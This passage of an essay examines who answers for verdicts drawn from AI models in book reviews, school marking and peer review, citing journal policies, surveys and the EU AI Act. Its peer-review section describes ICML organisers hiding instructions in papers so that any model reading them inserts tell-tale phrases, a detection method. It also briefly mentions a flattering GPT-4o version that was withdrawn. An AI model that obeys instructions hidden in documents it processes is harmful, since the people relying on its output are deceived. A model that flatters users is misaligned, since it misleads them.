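Elish studied a few accidents and their press coverage, so her work shows that people misplace blame in this way but not how often. It also doesn't excuse everyone who works directly with a machine. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a supplement with a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list for a company that supplied the supplement to newspapers, and he publicly accepted the blame for not checking it. He deserved much of the blame, since looking up fifteen titles takes a few minutes, but the company and the newspaper could have checked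 them too.

A teacher whose school gives her one evening to approve a model's marks for 150 essays is in a position closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island. She has the authority to change any mark but not enough time to find out which ones need changing.

### Credit for a borrowed verdict

The freelance writer would have earned little praise even if every book on his list had been real and well chosen. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) explain why users can earn blame for AI output more easily than credit. People usually earn credit for writing through skill and effort, and someone who types a short request contributes little of either. She can still deserve blame just by being careless about something she ought to have checked.

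Suppose the critic had taken from the model's output the verdict that the tables were the best thing in the monograph, and specialists agreed. Her readers would have reason to admire the verdict but little reason to admire her. If she had also repeated the model's claim that nobody had compiled such tables before, when a historian had done so in 1987, her readers could fairly blame her for the mistake.

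The asymmetry also arises without AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that a minor wrong may earn blame, but minimally decent behaviour doesn't seem enough to earn praise. A critic who printed a friend's opinion as her own would be in much the same position. Credit also depends on how much of the judging the user does. If the critic chose the standard, noticed that the model was repeating the book's introduction and went back to the tables herself, she deserves credit for that part.

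Readers can give her this credit only if they know what she did, so she has some reason to tell them. Unfortunately, she also has a reason to keep quiet, because she gets credit for everything as long as nobody finds out about the model.

### What a judge owes the person judged

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that even a correct decision by an AI can deprive people of recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. She thinks a judge owes this respect to a defendant at sentencing, and a doctor owes it to a patient when deciding on treatment. To give it, someone who appreciates what the decision will mean for that person's life has to endorse it and face its consequences. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and a judge who merely reads out a system's sentence has not done it. She adds that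 people who hand over such decisions also diminish themselves, because confronting particular cases keeps them asking whether the rules are just.

Susienka's complaint differs from the responsibility gap, which philosophers mostly discuss in connection with errors and harm. The complaint would remain even if the sentence were right and everyone knew whom to hold accountable.

She limits the argument to high-stakes decisions made by people whose roles already give them duties to the person concerned, which excludes most verdicts on books. Ranking the ideas in the *Origin*, for example, is not a decision about Darwin's life. A critic owes a living author honesty and a fair reading, but authors who publish invite strangers to judge their work, and a bad review rarely changes a life the way a prison sentence does.

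The argument does apply when people use a verdict on a book to decide something about its author. Suppose a university committee is considering the historian for a permanent post, and the salt-tax monograph is her main publication. The committee has duties to her as a candidate, and its verdict could end her career. On Susienka's view, the committee's members should reach that verdict themselves, even if a model would reach the same one.

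A weaker supporting argument is her objection that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them. She claims that probability tells us nothing about an individual case, but doctors rely on probabilities when they treat individual patients, and they would be worse doctors if they didn't. A model that has the full monograph is also responding to that particular book.

Her objection is stronger when a system uses facts about other people instead of looking at the work. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator awarded A-level grades with a formula that used each school's past results. About 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had estimated, and the government abandoned the formula four days after the grades were announced. A bright student at a school with poor results could reasonably say that nobody had judged her work.

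Susienka accepts that some people might prefer an AI decision, for example because they have experienced bias, and she would not necessarily stop them from having one. A student who thinks her teacher dislikes her might ask for a model to mark her work for the same reason. Letting the student choose seems compatible with respecting her, as long as she can still complain to a person.

### Responsibility by stage

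The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that responsibility becomes harder to assign when people and technology share a task. Dividing the work into stages helps, because different people control different stages.

| Stage | Who controls it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the standard | The user, or the institution that sets the task; if neither states a standard, the model's training supplies one | The user or institution, for whether the standard suits the purpose |
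| Training the model | The developer | The developer, for faults that affect many answers and for warning users about them |
| Asking | The user | The user, for supplying the text and wording the question fairly |
| Checking | The user, within the time available | The user, and an employer who allows too little time |
| Publishing or acting on the verdict | The person who signs it, and any editor or institution that can refuse it | The person who signs it, for the whole verdict; the editor or institution, for approving it |

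The last row departs from Matthias's principle that responsibility requires control. The critic has no control over how the developer trained the model, yet she should answer to her readers for everything in her review. She accepts that responsibility by signing the review, much as a newspaper's editor answers for articles other people wrote.

A person can answer for a verdict without taking all the blame for it. Suppose the critic asked the model to choose between two books, and it picked the second because it tends to pick whichever comes second. She should withdraw the verdict and explain what happened, but the developer deserves much of the blame if it knew about the tendency and told nobody. Only the developer can correct faults like this at their source, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

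### Rules for referees and authors

Most journals and conferences that let referees use AI still hold the referee responsible for the report. Lu and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o as a referee for finance papers, also collected the rules in force on 30 September 2026 at leading venues in computer science, finance, accounting and economics. The strictest venues ban AI completely, and the most permissive are conferences that provide AI reviews themselves.

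| Approach | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | *Contemporary Accounting Research* | Referees may not use generative AI, even to improve the wording of a finished report |
| Restriction | *Journal of Financial Economics* | Referees should not upload any part of a manuscript; private tools may help with language and literature searches if the referee discloses it |
| Choice | ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference | Authors may demand reviewers who use no language model, or allow limited use |
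| Permission | *Journal of Finance* | Referees may use AI to draft or edit reports and look up references, but must check its output and remain accountable |
| Provision | AAAI 2026, an AI conference | The conference adds AI reviews, without scores, to the human ones |

Even the permissive journals generally want the assessment to come from the referee. The *Review of Finance* says a model may not substitute for the referee's own evaluation. *Econometrica* also requires an independent evaluation, although it uses an AI tool to check conditionally accepted papers for technical and expository problems.

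Lu and colleagues think that strict and lenient rules share the premise that a model's verdict on a paper should not be trusted. But the *Management Science* requirement that all conclusions be the reviewer's own would make sense even if models were perfectly reliable, because an editor who doubts a report needs to be able to question someone about it.

The same idea explains why journals refuse to list AI systems as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors adopted a similar rule that year. Both rules apply regardless of how much of the text the system wrote, even if it wrote more than any person named on the paper.

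Such rules are hard to enforce, as ICML 2026 shows. The conference banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed the rest to use them for understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not for judging the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues surveyed the reviewers anonymously afterwards (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Of 732 who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use, such as having a model identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. Only about 1,300 of nearly 18,000 reviewers replied, and the survey excluded those the conference had already caught, so the true rates could be quite different.

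*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught some of the reviewers who used a model after agreeing not to. They hid instructions in each paper for any model reading it to include two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. Reviewers who pasted in a model's output often included both phrases without noticing. The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people under the ban, and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those people. The reviewers had to answer for breaking an agreement, and the organisers stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews.

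The ban changed behaviour somewhat. Among reviewers the conference randomly assigned to a policy, AI-detection software classified 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. But when reviewers from both groups scored the same paper, their scores differed by only 0.002 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. Many reviewers in both groups ignored their policy or didn't want to use a model, so using one could still affect scores.

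A ban might also be justified for reasons the scores don't measure. Some reviewers who avoided models thought they owed authors a personal reading. One wanted human readers to form their own opinion of his or her papers, and thought it "only fair that I should do the same for other people's papers". This resembles Susienka's argument, but it rests on reciprocity among colleagues, not on what is at stake for any one author.

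ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* made reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews under both policies. Most seemed to accept this. Kim and colleagues found that 82.6% of those who had used a model said they stood behind every substantive claim. But one reviewer did not feel complete ownership of the review, and another thought the model might have influenced the final judgement. People tend to underestimate how much a model's advice affects them, so some who stood behind their reviews may have been defending opinions they would not have held without it.

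### A private reader, a reviewer and a teacher

*Holding others responsible* cites Gary Watson's observation that a person is always responsible to others for something. When someone uses a model's verdict, how much they have to answer for depends largely on who those others are.

A reader who asks a model which of two novels to take on holiday answers to hardly anyone for the choice. If the novel is dull, she has wasted a few evenings. If she recommends it to a friend, she takes on some responsibility, but she can meet most of it by saying that she hasn't read the book and that a model suggested it.

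A reviewer answers to the author and to readers who may buy the book because of her. Disclosing that she used a model is honest, but it doesn't remove her responsibility, because she still chose to print the verdict. She should be able to explain why royal finance ranked ahead of the tables, and publish a correction if she was wrong. If she can't defend the ranking, she can leave it out and describe what the book contains.

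A teacher owes more, because a student can't take her essay to another teacher, and the grade may affect whether a university admits her. For a final examination, the teacher should read the essay herself and be prepared to explain and change the mark. A model could reasonably mark a weekly exercise alone if the students know that it does and can ask the teacher to look again. The school should be responsible for giving the teacher enough time to do so.

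The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including by marking students' work, as high-risk. Companies that supply them must make human oversight possible, and schools that use them must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. For systems used in education, they now begin on 2 December 2027.

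A system is classified by its intended purpose, so a general chatbot is not high-risk just because it can mark essays. But a school that turns one into a marking system may take on the legal duties of a supplier. This fits the division by stage, since the school would have chosen the purpose.

A California law of September 2026 forbids employers to leave the decision to fire someone to AI alone. It covers only workers, so it doesn't help a student with an unfair grade or an author with an unfair review. The effect of such a rule also depends on what counts as a human decision. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warned in 2019 that people who supervise automated systems may be reluctant to intervene and may be blamed for decisions they only partly controlled. A manager can put her name to forty dismissals in ten minutes, but an employee who asks her for the reasons will probably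 hear only what the system wrote.
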